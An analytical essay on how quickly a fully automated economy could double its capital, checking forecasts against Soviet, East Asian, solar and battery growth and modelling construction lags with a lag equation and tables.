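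Both results are close to the estimates for a fully automated economy, but they extrapolate far beyond what the Soviet economy did. They assume an endless supply of workers who consume nothing, and the first also assumes that farms and clothing factories could switch to making machines. The agreement makes Binder's figure more believable, but it does not show that an economy could invest four or five times as large a share of its output without running into new limits.

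Later Soviet growth mostly fits the second prediction. By the 1970s the surplus of workers was gone. Output had grown by 5.7% a year in the 1950s, but from 1980 to 1985 it grew by only 2.0% a year, even though capital still grew by 6.3%. Adding machines raised output less when there were few new workers to use them. However, Allen puts most of the blame on disastrous investment decisions and the diversion of research to the military, while many other specialists blame poor incentives to innovate. Labour shortages may explain only part of the slowdown.

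East Asia gives a less direct test because Young's growth rates are for output. Between 1960 and 1984, Singapore raised investment from 11% of GDP to 47%, while Hong Kong's share stayed roughly constant. Yet from the mid-1960s to about 1990, Singapore's GDP grew only a little faster, at 8.5% a year compared with 7.3%. Singapore's workforce grew 4.5% a year, which is fast for a workforce but slow compared with the growth of machines in a country investing almost half its output. Binder would expect diminishing returns to machines when workers are limited. But a sceptic could cite the same figures as evidence that economies cannot make good use of very high investment, whether the limit is workers, managers or something else.

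The historical cases therefore support the claim that labour limited past growth, but they cannot establish what would limit growth after full automation. Even the country that invested the largest share of its output consumed about half of it, and none of these countries could add to its workforce by building robots. Some obstacles, such as the time needed to build a power station, matter much less at 10% growth than at 80%, so they could have gone unnoticed.

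### Assumed and observed doubling times

The last column of the table shows the closest observed doubling time divided by the assumed one. A ratio of 8 means the estimate requires growth eight times as fast as the comparison case, and a ratio below 1 means faster growth has already happened. The assumed times are all calculations or forecasts.

The comparison for all physical capital is the Soviet Union in the 1950s. Using the 5.6-year figure for South Korea instead would lower those ratios by about a quarter. Estimates of world output are harder to compare, because the world as a whole has no richer economy to catch up with. In Epoch AI's GATE model, world output grows 12% a year once AI does 40% of tasks. *Announcing GATE* gives a range of 2 to 20 times the recent growth rate of 3% a year for the whole period of automation, and the top of that range would double output in 18 months.

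| Estimate | What doubles | Assumed doubling time | Closest observed doubling time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, today's technology | Robots and other machines | 1 year | Soviet capital stock, 7.6 years | 7.6 |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, plants run around the clock | All physical capital | 11 months | Soviet capital stock, 7.6 years | 8.3 |
| The same, with lags and costlier mining and energy | All physical capital | 14 months | Soviet capital stock, 7.6 years | 6.5 |
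| The same, with people saving by the Ramsey rule | All physical capital | 2.2 years | Soviet capital stock, 7.6 years | 3.5 |
| Binder, half of output reinvested | All physical capital | 20 months | Soviet capital stock, 7.6 years | 4.6 |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, methods suited to cheap labour | All physical capital | 4–8 months | Soviet capital stock, 7.6 years | 11–23 |
| Forethought, nanotechnology | Robots and other machines | 1 week | Soviet capital stock, 7.6 years | About 400 |
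| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, first doubling | Electricity generation | 4 years | China, 6.1 years | 1.5 |
| The same, second doubling | Electricity generation | 2 years | China, 6.1 years | 3 |
| Binder's very light solar system | Electricity generation | 16 days | China, 6.1 years | About 140 |
| Hanson, computers do all jobs | World output | 18 months | World output, 20–25 years | 13–17 |
| Davidson's threshold for explosive growth | World output | 2.6 years | World output, 20–25 years | 8–10 |
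| Epoch AI's GATE, 40% of tasks automated | World output | 6.1 years | World output, 20–25 years | 3–4 |
| Epoch AI's GATE, top of its range | World output | 18 months | World output, 20–25 years | 13–17 |
| Jones, fast case in 2040 | US income per person | 5.7 years | Taiwan's GDP per person, 10 years | 1.8 |
| Forethought, humanoid method before corrections | Humanoid robots | 5 months | Yearly humanoid production, 6 months | 1.2 |
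| Denain and Rivière, plausible range | Yearly humanoid production | 6–8 months | US wartime tanks, 5.6 months | 0.7–0.9 |
| Todd, converted car plants | Yearly robot production | 3.6 months | US wartime tanks, 5.6 months | 1.6 |
| Carl Feynman's miniature machine shops | Small steel machines | 5 weeks | US wartime tanks, 5.6 months | 5 |

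## Solar and battery manufacturing as a benchmark

Solar panels are the best-documented of the goods that Forethought cites as having doubled in about two years. They are a better test than smartphones or wartime tanks because making them requires a long chain of specialised factories, all of which had to grow. Most measures of solar growth have doubled every two to three years over the past decade. In 2026, however, yearly installations are falling and many of the factories are idle.

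### Measures of solar growth

Solar capacity is usually measured in gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt of panels produces a billion watts in full sun, but night and cloud cut average output over a year to about an eighth of that.

IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026), a report from a research programme linked to the International Energy Agency (IEA), gives yearly installations and total installed capacity. Jäger-Waldau (2026), in *Snapshot of photovoltaics*, estimates solar cell production, and Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) gives the electricity generated. The doubling times are calculated from these figures.

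| Quantity | Growth | Doubling time | Doubling time at the 2025 growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory capacity, 2021–25 | About 300 to 1,358 GW a year | About 2 years | – |
| Cells made, 2014–25 | 51 to 878 GW a year | 2.7 years | 5.0 years |
| Yearly installations, 2015–25 | 51 to 698 GW a year | 2.6 years | 4.7 years |
| Installed power, 2015–25 | 231 to 2,974 GW | 2.7 years | 2.6 years |
| Electricity generated, 2015–25 | 256 to 2,778 terawatt-hours a year | 2.9 years | 2.7 years |

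The figure for factory capacity is the roughest. In 2022, Fortune India reported the IEA's view that capacity for the main components would have to more than double to support 630 GW of installations a year. This implies that the complete supply chain could then support about 300 GW a year. By the end of 2025, the production step with the least capacity could supply 1,358 GW a year.

Growth has been uneven. Annual installations rose 93% in 2023, but only 11% in total between 2017 and 2019, when China cut its subsidies. Total installed power grew faster than annual installations in 2025, but would take 4.3 years to double if installations stayed at their 2025 level.

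Other counts of installations in 2025 are a little lower. The industry association SolarPower Europe puts them at 664 GW, up 12%, according to RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established* (2026). Counting is difficult partly because some countries report the capacity of the grid connection instead of the capacity of the panels, which can be up to twice as high. These differences are small compared with a thirteenfold increase over ten years.

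### From polysilicon to panels

Chemical plants first purify silicon into polysilicon. Furnaces melt it and form it into ingots, which wire saws slice into thin wafers. Cell factories treat the wafers so that light makes a current flow through them, and module factories wire the cells together and seal them behind glass.

The capacities in the table are from Jäger-Waldau. The build times and costs are rough industry figures for new plants in China, where factories are much cheaper than in the West.

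| Step | Time to build and start up | Capital cost per GW of yearly capacity | World capacity, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 18–24 months | $25–35 million | 1,763 GW |
| Ingots and wafers | 9–12 months | $30–40 million | 1,358 GW |
| Cells | 9–12 months | $20–30 million | 1,584 GW |
| Modules | 3–6 months | About $10 million | 1,635 GW |

Polysilicon production is theslowest step to expand, and it was the one that fell behind. The price of polysilicon rose from about $7 a kilogram in mid-2020 to more than $35 in 2022. Panel prices rose by about 20% in a year because of supply bottlenecks and expensive raw materials, according to Green Building Africa's *Diversifying Solar PV Supply Chains Will Reduce Risk of Manufacturer Bankruptsy*. Despite the shortage, installations still rose 18% in 2021 and 40% in 2022.

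High prices also gave companies a strong reason to build. A Chinese polysilicon plant costs very roughly $15 to build per kilogram of yearly capacity. If it sold polysilicon at $35 a kilogram and spent $10 on running costs, it would earn $25 a kilogram and recover its construction cost in about seven months. New plants opened in late 2022 and 2023, and by mid-2023 the price had fallen below $10 a kilogram. At that price, the same plant would recover none of its construction cost. Payback times based on prices during a shortage, like Forethought's estimate for humanoid robots, can therefore become much longer once supply catches up.

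Polysilicon production went from the step with the least capacity to the one with the most, with 30% more than wafers by the end of 2025. Jäger-Waldau warns that a significant part of the capacity is in older production lines that probably cannot compete, but even without them, capacity would far exceed market needs.

### Battery factories and lithium

Batteries have grown at a similar speed. The figures below are rounded industry estimates, except those for grid storage. One gigawatt-hour (GWh) of batteries can deliver a gigawatt for an hour.

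| Quantity | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of cell factories, 2022–24 | 1,700 to just over 3,000 GWh a year | A little over 2 years |
| Batteries for electric vehicles, 2021–24 | 330 to 950 GWh a year | 2.0 years |
| Lithium mined, 2020–24 | 82,000 to 240,000 tonnes a year | 2.6 years |
| Grid storage installed, 2025–26 (forecast) | 307 to 459 GWh a year | 1.7 years |

The storage figures are from the research firm BloombergNEF, as reported in Energy-Storage.news' *BloombergNEF forecasts 158GW of global energy storage deployments in 2026* (2026). Other counts for 2025 range from about 250 to 315 GWh.

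A battery cell factory costs roughly $60 million per GWh of yearly capacity in China and more in the West. Todd notes that Tesla can build its very large factories in about two years. Lithium was the material that ran short, and a new lithium mine usually takes longer to build than a factory, often five years or more.

At the start of 2021, lithium carbonate, the form in which much of the metal is sold, cost around 55,000 yuan a tonne in China. By November 2022 it cost nearly 600,000 yuan. A kilowatt-hour of battery needs about 0.6 kilograms of it, so at these prices the cost of the lithium rose from about $5 to $50 per kilowatt-hour. Many manufacturers had long-term contracts at lower prices, and average battery prices rose only about 7% in 2022. Then new mines opened and demand grew more slowly than miners had expected. Lithium carbonate fell to about 100,000 yuan a tonne by the end of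 2023 and 60,000 by the middle of 2025.

Battery prices followed, falling by 20% in 2024 and by more than 9% in 2025, according to Jäger-Waldau. Ember gives a larger fall of 45% for 2025, probably because its figure covers batteries for grid storage, while Jäger-Waldau's covers lithium batteries in general. Investment in battery factories is still growing faster than the market, so manufacturers can make far more cells than they sell. In 2024, they had about three times the capacity they needed.

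Polysilicon and lithium were harder to supply partly because construction was slow, but also because solar companies buy nearly all the world's polysilicon and battery makers use well over four-fifths of its lithium. When solar or battery production doubled, the supply of polysilicon or lithium had to nearly double too. Steel and electricity caused less trouble because the two industries used so little of the world's output.

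### What made this growth possible

The factories are easy to copy because Chinese equipment makers sell standard production lines, and a company that has built one cell factory can build another almost identical one. The lines are also cheap. At about $100 million per GW for the whole chain, duplicating all 1,358 GW would cost about $136 billion, less than a third of the $436 billion that, according to Jäger-Waldau, the world invested in solar power in 2025.

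Government support mattered too. IEA's *The world needs more diverse solar panel supply chains* credits Chinese policies that expanded both the production of panels and the market for them. China invested more than $50 billion in solar factories between 2011 and 2022, ten times as much as Europe. Some of this money was private, but manufacturers also received loans from state-owned banks and cheap land and electricity from local governments.

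China built up its solar supply chain in stages. PV Tech's *Global solar PV manufacturing capacity could meet deployment needs in 2030* reports that the country already made about 80% of the world's wafers in 2010 but had less than 30% of polysilicon capacity. By 2022 it had more than 75% of polysilicon capacity. Cheap power was especially important for polysilicon because purifying silicon takes so much electricity. IEA's *China currently dominates global solar PV supply chains* reports that fossil fuels supplied most of the electricity for solar manufacturing. So the industry did not grow by running on electricity from its own panels, even though panels fairly quickly generate as much energy as was used to make them.

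Todd's assumption that robot costs fall 20% per doubling comes from solar power, but panel prices have recently fallen much faster. Installed solar capacity grew about 2.5-fold, or 1.3 doublings, between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, so on Todd's assumption costs should have fallen by about 25%. IEA PVPS reports that panel prices in China fell by more than 60% from early 2023 levels. Much of the difference came from the end of the polysilicon shortage and from manufacturers selling at a loss. A learning curve estimated from these prices would therefore overstate how much production methods had improved.

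### Idle factories and falling installations

In 2025, the world's solar cell factories ran at about 55% of capacity because the industry had built about twice as much as the market needed. Companies cut prices to keep their plants running. More than 90% of major Chinese manufacturers were making losses, according to pv magazine's *Over 90% of China's solar supply chain is reporting losses, says IEA* (2026). The combined losses of the largest companies rose from about $4.4 billion in 2024 to almost $5.5 billion in 2025. More than 70 companies have declared bankruptcy since 2024, according to Infobae's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026).

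Forecasters then came to expect the solar market to shrink. In early 2025, BloombergNEF expected the world to install 753 GW in 2026, according to pv magazine's *BNEF flags potential global solar slowdown in 2026 as China cools* (2025). By late November 2026, it expected 556 GW, 15% less than in 2025, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). SolarPower Europe expected a smaller fall of 8%.

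China accounts for most of the decline. In June 2025, the government stopped guaranteeing a fixed price for electricity from new solar farms and made developers compete in auctions. Developers rushed to finish projects before the change and installed 92 GW in May alone. In the first nine months of 2026, China added 111 GW, less than half as much as a year earlier, according to pv magazine's *China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound* (2026). The earlier rush therefore explains some of this fall.

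All the panels in a region produce most of their power around midday, so each new solar farm lowers the midday price for itself and its neighbours. When the grid cannot carry the power, operators have to switch panels off. Joule Post reports that developers in China are postponing projects that would return less than about 6.5% to 8% a year. In the first half of 2026, China curtailed enough clean electricity to supply Mexico for a year, according to Daily Sabah's *World to add less clean energy capacity for 1st time* (2026).

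Demand therefore limited factory output in both 2025 and 2026. If panels had been scarce, factories would have run at full capacity and made large profits. Most manufacturers still lost money in 2026, even though panel prices rose by 10–30%. Trade barriers are a likelier explanation than scarcity for prices in the United States, where panels cost about three times as much as in Europe.

But weak demand for panels partly reflects a shortage of other equipment. Francesco La Camera, the head of the International Renewable Energy Agency, told Reuters that the main cause of the 2026 slowdown was that transmission had not kept up with generation. IEA PVPS also reports that American projects were waiting for grid connections and electrical components. Storage had also grown more slowly than solar power, but it is beginning to catch up. Ember estimates that the batteries installed in 2025 could move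 14% of that year's additional solar generation to other times of day, and over 50% in Chile and Australia.

The slowdown may not last. SolarPower Europe expects growth to resume in 2027 and installations to reach 864 GW in 2030. In late 2025, BloombergNEF did not expect installations to reach that level until 2035. Growth in either forecast would be far slower than a doubling every two or three years. Both forecasts deserve some doubt, since BloombergNEF notes that most analysts underestimated solar for nearly two decades.

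### What a tenfold larger industry would need

Solar investment in 2025 was about 0.4% of world economic output. An industry ten times larger would install about 7,000 GW a year. Reaching that size would take 3.3 doublings, or 7 to 10 years if each doubling takes two to three years. The table shows estimates of what this would require, based on rough figures for the materials in today's solar farms and rooftop systems.

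| Input | Needed per GW installed | Share of world output at 700 GW a year | Share at 7,000 GW a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 30,000–70,000 tonnes | 1–3% | 11–26% |
| Glass | 40,000–50,000 tonnes | 15–20% | 150–200% |
| Copper | 3,000–5,000 tonnes | 8–13% | 75–125% |
| Electricity for manufacturing | 0.3–0.5 terawatt-hours | About 1% | 7–11% |

The percentages are relative to current world production, which is about 1.85 billion tonnes of steel, 150–200 million tonnes of glass, 28 million tonnes of refined copper and, as implied by Ember's figures, about 31,700 terawatt-hours of electricity. They exclude new power lines, which would need much more copper.

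The industry could probably get enough steel and electricity by outbidding other users, but it would need many new glassworks and roughly all the copper the world now refines. Engineers could reduce these needs by using aluminium cables or thinner glass. Manufacturers have already cut the silver in each panel and begun to replace it with copper, though this adds to copper demand. POWER's *IEA Calls for More Diverse Solar PV Supply Chains* put solar's share of world silver production at about 10% in 2022. Yearly installations are now roughly four times their 2021 level, so without these savings the industry would take about 40%, and an industry ten times larger would need four times the world's output.

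Customers would also be harder to find. The panels installed in one year would generate about 7,400 terawatt-hours a year, nearly a quarter of the world's present electricity supply. Factories, vehicles and data centres would have to grow almost as quickly to use that electricity.

The solar industry shows that human workers can double a long and fairly complicated supply chain every two to three years for more than a decade. Todd treats growth of 30% a year, which many large companies have sustained, as a lower bound for robots. Solar cell production grew at nearly that rate, 29.6% a year, for 11 years. Faster growth was probably possible, since demand often limited production and factory capacity doubled about every two years even with many plants idle. If demand had been unlimited, production might have doubled in well under two years, at least for a while.

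That still falls short of doubling all physical capital every year, because solar companies bought most of their materials from much larger industries. When solar and battery makers had to wait for new supplies of polysilicon and lithium, the prices of those materials rose five- to tenfold. Lithium mining took 2.6 years to double, even though prices were that high for part of the period.

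## How lead times change the result

Solar and battery makers had to wait for new polysilicon plants and lithium mines, and a fully automated economy would also have to wait for its factories and mines to be built. Resources tied up in a half-built factory produce nothing until it opens. These delays lengthen the doubling time of physical capital, but by less than the length of the delay. If capital would double in about ten months without delays, a two-year lag on all of it raises the doubling time to 1.8 years, and a ten-year lag raises it to 4.3 years.

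### The lag equation

Take an economy with one kind of capital that reinvests all its output after replacing what wears out. Let r be the rate at which its capital would grow if new machines worked at once, and let L be the lag in years. The capital that starts work today comes from resources that the economy committed L years ago, when it had a smaller stock, K(t − L). The stock therefore grows by

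dK/dt = rK(t − L).

If the stock grows steadily at a continuous rate g, it was smaller L years ago by a factor of e^(gL), where e is about 2.718. Today's additions are then r/e^(gL) of the present stock, and this fraction is the growth rate itself. So

g × e^(gL) = r.

Because g appears twice, the equation is quickest to solve by trial and error. Suppose r is 0.8 and the lag is two years. A guess of 0.4 for g makes the left side 0.89, which is too high, while 0.377 makes it 0.80. The table gives the solutions for other lags.

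| Lag | Growth rate, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.9 years |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 1.4 years |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 1.8 years |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 2.9 years |
| 10 years | 0.16 | 4.3 years |

With a ten-year lag, the economy doubles more than twice before a project started today produces anything, because projects started earlier keep opening in the meantime. The doubling time would reach ten years only if the lag on all capital were about 35 years.

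The equation slightly understates how much lead times slow growth, because companies must also order replacements for worn-out capital in advance. If capital produces 0.9 of its value each year and 0.1 wears out, r is 0.8 and the equation becomes (g + 0.1) × e^(gL) = 0.9. With a two-year lag, the doubling time is 2.0 years instead of 1.8.

Lead times matter proportionally more the faster an economy grows. If a factory takes a year to build, the capital it adds today comes from last year's output, which was much smaller than this year's in a fast-growing economy but nearly the same in a slow-growing one.

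| Doubling time without a lag | Doubling time with a one-year lag | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 20.7 years | 1.03 |
| 5 years | 5.7 years | 1.1 |
| 10 months | 17 months | 1.6 |
| 5 months | 11 months | 2.2 |
| 1 week | 14 weeks | 14 |

Construction delays have little effect on today's growth statistics but could be the main limit on growth in the fastest estimates. With a one-year delay, machines that reproduced their own value 22 times as fast would cut the doubling time only from 11 months to 14 weeks. For capital to double every week, new equipment would therefore have to start work within days, however productive it is.

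### Why only half the construction time counts

A factory that takes a year to build imposes a lag of less than a year, because builders don't commit everything on the first day. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of a six-month build, where materials are tied up for anywhere from six months to almost no time, depending on when they are used, and for about three months on average. Binder therefore sets the effective lag at half the construction time.

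Treating a build as a single lag of half its length works well for short builds. If spending is even over a build of B years, the exact growth rate is ln(1 + rB)/B, where r is the annual growth rate with no build time. With r at 0.8 and a two-year build, capital doubles in 17.4 months, compared with 17.0 months for a one-year lag. The gap is larger for a ten-year build, where capital doubles in 3.2 years, compared with 2.9 years for a five-year lag.

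But halving is wrong for any delay after the building is complete. While engineers test machines and get a production line to run reliably, the whole factory is built but not yet in production. A month of this work slows growth about as much as two months of construction, and the work can take a long time. Denain and Rivière think setting up the production line, which includes installing precision equipment and developing the process, is a more important part of making a factory than constructing the building.

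Forethought treats build times as a small correction in its factory method. With a year-long build, and so a six-month lag, the doubling time based on 2022 figures rises only from 1.4 years to 1.8, before depreciation. In the most optimistic case, where AI quadruples the factories' output, the doubling time would rise from 4 months to between 7 and 8, which is no longer a small correction.

On the other hand, Forethought is too pessimistic about lags in its humanoid method. It expects that a five-month doubling time would require building factories in weeks, but the build time can exceed the doubling time because a growing economy can have several generations of factories under construction at once. Adding the six-month lag from a year-long build to the uncorrected humanoid figures raises the doubling time from 3.5 months to only 6.5, even if the lag applies to all the capital and construction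 is no faster than today.

### Binder's results with lags

A model with many industries needs a separate lag for each kind of capital. Binder's method multiplies the capital an industry needs by e^(gL), where g is the annual growth rate and L is the lag in years, which depends on what the capital is made of. At a growth rate of 0.5, a building with a two-year lag counts as 2.7 times its actual value, because the resources in it could have grown by that much elsewhere. Since the growth rate and these multiples depend on each other, the method starts with a guessed rate, solves the model for a new one, and repeats until the rate stops changing.

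*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses one lag for structures, which make up about 49% of the capital by value, and another for everything else. The table shows growth rates, with doubling times in brackets, for an economy that runs its plants around the clock, reinvests everything and pays Binder's central costs for robots and computing.

| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
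|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 (11 months) | 0.73 (11) | 0.68 (12) | 0.60 (14) | 0.49 (17) |
| 5 weeks | 0.75 (11 months) | 0.70 (12) | 0.66 (13) | 0.59 (14) | 0.48 (17) |
| 3 months | 0.70 (12 months) | 0.66 (13) | 0.63 (13) | 0.57 (15) | 0.47 (18) |
| 6 months | 0.64 (13 months) | 0.61 (14) | 0.58 (14) | 0.54 (15) | 0.46 (18) |

A two-year lag for structures lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.49. This fall is smaller than the one-sector equation gives for the same lag, mainly because structures are only half of the capital and the other half has no lag. Applying the equation with half the capital lagged gives about 0.45, close to Binder's figure. The detailed tables therefore add little to the basic result, so errors in the data on individual industries matter less here.

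Binder says in his later essay that output still doubles in well under two years with construction delays included, and all the entries in the table are consistent with this. The summary results in the series use lags of one month for equipment and six months for structures. The six-month lag is more conservative than it looks because it corresponds to a year-long build, and Binder thinks robot crews could finish most structures in three to six months.

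In these results, lags also reduce growth by a larger percentage when growth is faster. Once costlier mining and energy are included, adding the same two lags cuts the growth rate by 12% if plants keep their current hours (from 0.51 to 0.45) and by 21% if they never stop (from 1.20 to 0.95).

Binder's rates are slightly too low because he counts part of the delay twice. The capital accounts already include the cost of financing a factory during construction. At 5% interest, a two-year lag adds about 10% to the measured cost of capital. Binder leaves this in and then adjusts for the full lag at the economy's growth rate. He ignores the overlap because growth is so much faster than 5%.

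For the third part of his series, Binder replaced the two lags with separate ones for each sector and got a growth rate of 0.68. The first version gives 0.66 with a six-month lag for structures and five weeks for equipment, so the extra detail hardly changes the answer. It does, however, make the assumptions easier to inspect:

- **Permits take no time.** Binder removes all regulatory and administrative delay.
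- **Nobody waits in a queue.** A large power transformer has a lag of three months, the time it takes to make one, although buyers now wait years for delivery. Ships get 12 months and aircraft 9 to 12, again without the backlog of orders.
- **Crews match the fastest builds on record.** Robots work day and night and assemble many parts in advance.
- **Heavy industries start up quickly.** Nineteen industries, including metals, chemicals and chipmaking, need time to reach useful output after construction. Binder cuts that time to roughly a third.

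Some steps take a minimum amount of time, however large the workforce. Concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and chip factories need time to reduce the share of faulty chips. Binder also includes the time that goods spend in production and transport. Most factories take one to three weeks to turn materials into goods, but an advanced chip now takes about 90 days.

### How long factories take to build

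Tesla's car factory in Shanghai is the standard example of fast construction. *The AI Industrial Explosion* says it was built in 168 days, or five and a half months, while Denain and Rivière say it took eight months from breaking ground to trial production. The two figures would agree if the 168 days were working days, which at five a week come to nearly eight months. Otherwise, the shorter figure probably leaves out some of the work needed to start the production line.

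| Type of project | Time | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Shanghai factory | 168 days | *The AI Industrial Explosion* |
| The same, to trial production | 8 months | Denain and Rivière |
| New factory in China, with unlimited money and demand | 6–9 months | Denain and Rivière |
| New factory in China, usual time | 10–12 months | Denain and Rivière |
| New factory in most Western countries | 2 years or more | Denain and Rivière |
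| Factories in general | 1–2 years | Forethought and *The AI Industrial Explosion* |

Western companies can avoid some of the delay by converting old plants. Ford's 3-million-square-foot factory in Louisville switched from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months, according to Denain and Rivière. Conversion saves little time in China, where building a new plant takes no longer.

Denain and Rivière's estimates describe projects that people run, so they do not contradict Binder's shorter times for robot crews. The gap between China and the West is more informative because both have access to much the same machinery, so the longer Western times must come largely from permits, management, labour and builders' experience. An automated economy could improve all of these except permits, which depend on governments. But the Shanghai plant is a car factory, which is a favourable case. A chip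 factory needs far more precise equipment and a long period of adjustment before it works well, so a record for one kind of building is weak evidence for others.

### Which assumptions matter most

The table's baseline assumes that structures take six months to build, which gives them a lag of three months, and that equipment starts work within five weeks. The other rows each change one assumption, except where two changes are listed. The last two rows come from the lag equation, assuming half the capital is in structures, and the rest come from Binder's table.

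| Change | Growth rate, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Builds take a year, as they usually do in China | 0.66 | 13 months |
| Equipment takes six months to start work | 0.61 | 14 months |
| Builds take two years, as in much of the West | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Builds take two years and builders commit everything at the start | 0.48 | 17 months |
| All new capital waits a further year before starting work | 0.46 | 18 months |
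| All new capital waits a further five years | 0.23 | 35 months |

The choice of construction record is one of the least important assumptions. Replacing 168 days with eight months would lengthen the doubling time by less than two weeks, and even slow Western construction adds only about two months. The assumption that nobody waits for permits, deliveries or a grid connection matters much more, because all the capital in a finished plant sits idle if the plant cannot run. American solar projects already have this problem. A transformer may be a tiny part of a factory's cost, but the other machines are useless until it arrives.

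A wait does this much damage only if the capital is already in place. A company that applied for its permits before buying anything would leave few resources idle, and if growth were predictable, it could apply years ahead. A year of paperwork before construction is therefore much less harmful than a year of inspections afterwards. The paperwork would still slow growth if regulators refused to consider applications that early or could process only a fixed number each year.

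Leaving out order backlogs is reasonable for an economy in balanced growth, where transformer factories expand as fast as demand for transformers. It is much less reasonable for the first few years after automation, when demand for machinery would jump and buyers would join queues that are already long. Binder's lags therefore best describe an economy that has been growing quickly for some time.

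### Starting many projects at once

The most direct objection to short doubling times is that some projects take longer than the doubling time. A reader of Forethought's note on the industrial explosion gave mines as an example. By the reader's figures, a new mine typically needs more than a decade of exploration and study before companies know whether it is worth building. Planning and environmental permits take another 1.8 years, and construction and the start of production take 2.6. The reader argued that shortages of raw materials would make theoretical doubling times irrelevant, since even applying existing technology to known but poorer deposits is much too slow to match such growth.

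One of the note's two researchers replied that capital could double more often than every three years even if mines take three years to build. If the number of robots doubled every year, the economy could increase its number of mines eightfold every three years. It would have to use a larger share of its robots to build mines, but mines cost much less than the rest of the capital that industry needs.

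The arithmetic in this reply is right, and the lag equation follows from the same reasoning. The resources the strategy needs depend on how much has to be under construction at once. If a mine takes three years to build, an economy with one mine needs seven more under construction to grow eightfold in that time. If capital doubles every T years and takes L years to build, the amount under construction is 2^(L/T) − 1 times the working stock.

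| Lead time | Doubling every 20 years | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.04 times the working stock | 0.4 times | 1 times |
| 3 years | 0.1 times | 1.8 times | 7 times |
| 5 years | 0.2 times | 4.7 times | 31 times |
| 10 years | 0.4 times | 31 times | 1,023 times |

These figures count whole projects, most of which have only just begun. If spending is spread evenly over each build, the money already spent on unfinished mines would be 2.4 times the value of the working mines with a three-year lead time, and 147 times with a ten-year lead time.

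Whether an economy can still double quickly with such long lead times depends on how much of its capital has them. The next table shows solutions of the lag equation for an economy that would double every 12 months without lags. Part of its capital has a long lag, the rest has none, and the equation covers both parts together. The calculation assumes that builders commit the full cost at the start, which overstates the delay.

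| Share of capital with the lag | Doubling time with a 3-year lag | Doubling time with a 10-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13 months | 20 months |
| 10% | 16 months | 30 months |
| 100% | 29 months | 55 months |

The reply that mining is too small to matter much holds if mines take three years to build. Mining is only about 1% of US output, and although its share of capital may be higher, a three-year lag on even a tenth of all capital would add only four months to a one-year doubling time. The reply is much less convincing if lead times are ten years. A ten-year lag on just 1% of capital would add eight months, because keeping up with yearly doublings would require about ten times as much capital as the whole economy has.

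The result therefore depends on how much of a mine's lead time ties up a lot of capital. Exploration and permits account for most of the reader's total, and they probably use far fewer resources than construction. If enough deposits exist, an economy could explore many sites at once without committing much capital. The researcher asked how much of the delay came from bureaucracy, and how much faster mining could be if people or robots worked day and night and companies spent ten times as much. Nobody in the exchange had an answer, so it is unclear which row of the table a real mining industry would resemble.

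The reader also asked how anyone would finance new mines if AI pushed interest rates very high. The researcher answered that companies would have huge revenues to invest and could save money by building equipment that doesn't last as long. The lag equation already includes the cost of high interest rates. When capital can double every year elsewhere, a mine that opens in three years has to be worth eight times what it cost. That factor of eight is the equation's e^(gL) term, so subtracting a further amount for high interest rates would count the delay twice.

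A harder problem is that companies would have to start these mines before they needed them. With one-year doublings and a three-year lead time, seven-eighths of the mines open three years from now would be meant for demand that doesn't exist today. Solar manufacturers built only about twice the capacity they needed and lost billions of dollars. Mining companies that expected yearly doublings and got slower growth would do far worse, and cautious ones would start fewer mines, which would slow growth. AI might forecast demand better than people do, but it could not remove the risk of a war or a change in the law.

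Readers had a similar argument about chip factories in the discussion of the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Binder wrote that the economy can compensate for longer lead times by making the industry larger, and that chips need only a small share of all physical capital. The reader who had raised the problem doubted that money could speed up such a complex industry, and thought chips might hold growth back after the fourth doubling, if not during the first. Another reader suggested separating the most advanced chips from simpler ones, because the advanced ones depend on specialised lithography machines that are hard to make in larger numbers. Binder had not investigated chips in detail and said he might have missed a bottleneck inside a broader industry.

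A large company can use its size to make up for long lead times only if it can run many projects at once. With enough equipment and skilled labour, it can build eight identical factories at the same time, but its size cannot shorten a sequence in which each step depends on the last, such as building a new kind of machine, learning from its faults and then designing the next. In the lag equation, every new plant is a copy of one that already works. Binder makes the same assumption when he holds technology fixed.

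Starting many projects at once cannot increase supply until the first ones are finished. If new mines take three years to build, only those already under construction when automation arrives will open in the first three years. If the number of robots doubled every year, there would be eight times as many by then, but little more metal. For mines to catch up in the third year, companies would have to start building seven times the existing number immediately. If mines were 1% of all capital, the economy could afford this, since it would cost about a tenth of the first-year output left after replacing worn-out capital. With a ten-year lead time, the same strategy would cost about ten times the value of the entire capital stock, so the first decade of growth would have to rely on existing mines, recycled metal and substitutes.

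The steady growth rates in Binder's lag tables leave out this early period. His separate model of the transition includes it, and in that model industries expand at very different speeds. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery and metal production double within months, construction takes somewhat longer, and utilities grow slowest.

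## Which sectors grow slowest

A factory that builds factories needs robots, chips, energy and metal, and more of one rarely makes up for a shortage of another. In an economy that has just become automated, these inputs don't expand together as they would in balanced growth, because industries start at different sizes and grow at different speeds. Binder expects electricity to grow slowest among the industries that matter most for growth, but some of his readers expect mines or chip factories to be slower.

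### Four inputs and a fixed recipe

Suppose an economy makes 100 machines a year, and each takes one unit of robot work, one of chips, one of energy and one of metal. The supply of robots doubles every six months, chips every year, energy every two years and metal every four years. At first, half the metal goes into machines and half into consumer goods.

| | Start | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
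| Robot work | 100 | 1,600 | 25,600 | 6.6 million |
| Chips | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 25,600 |
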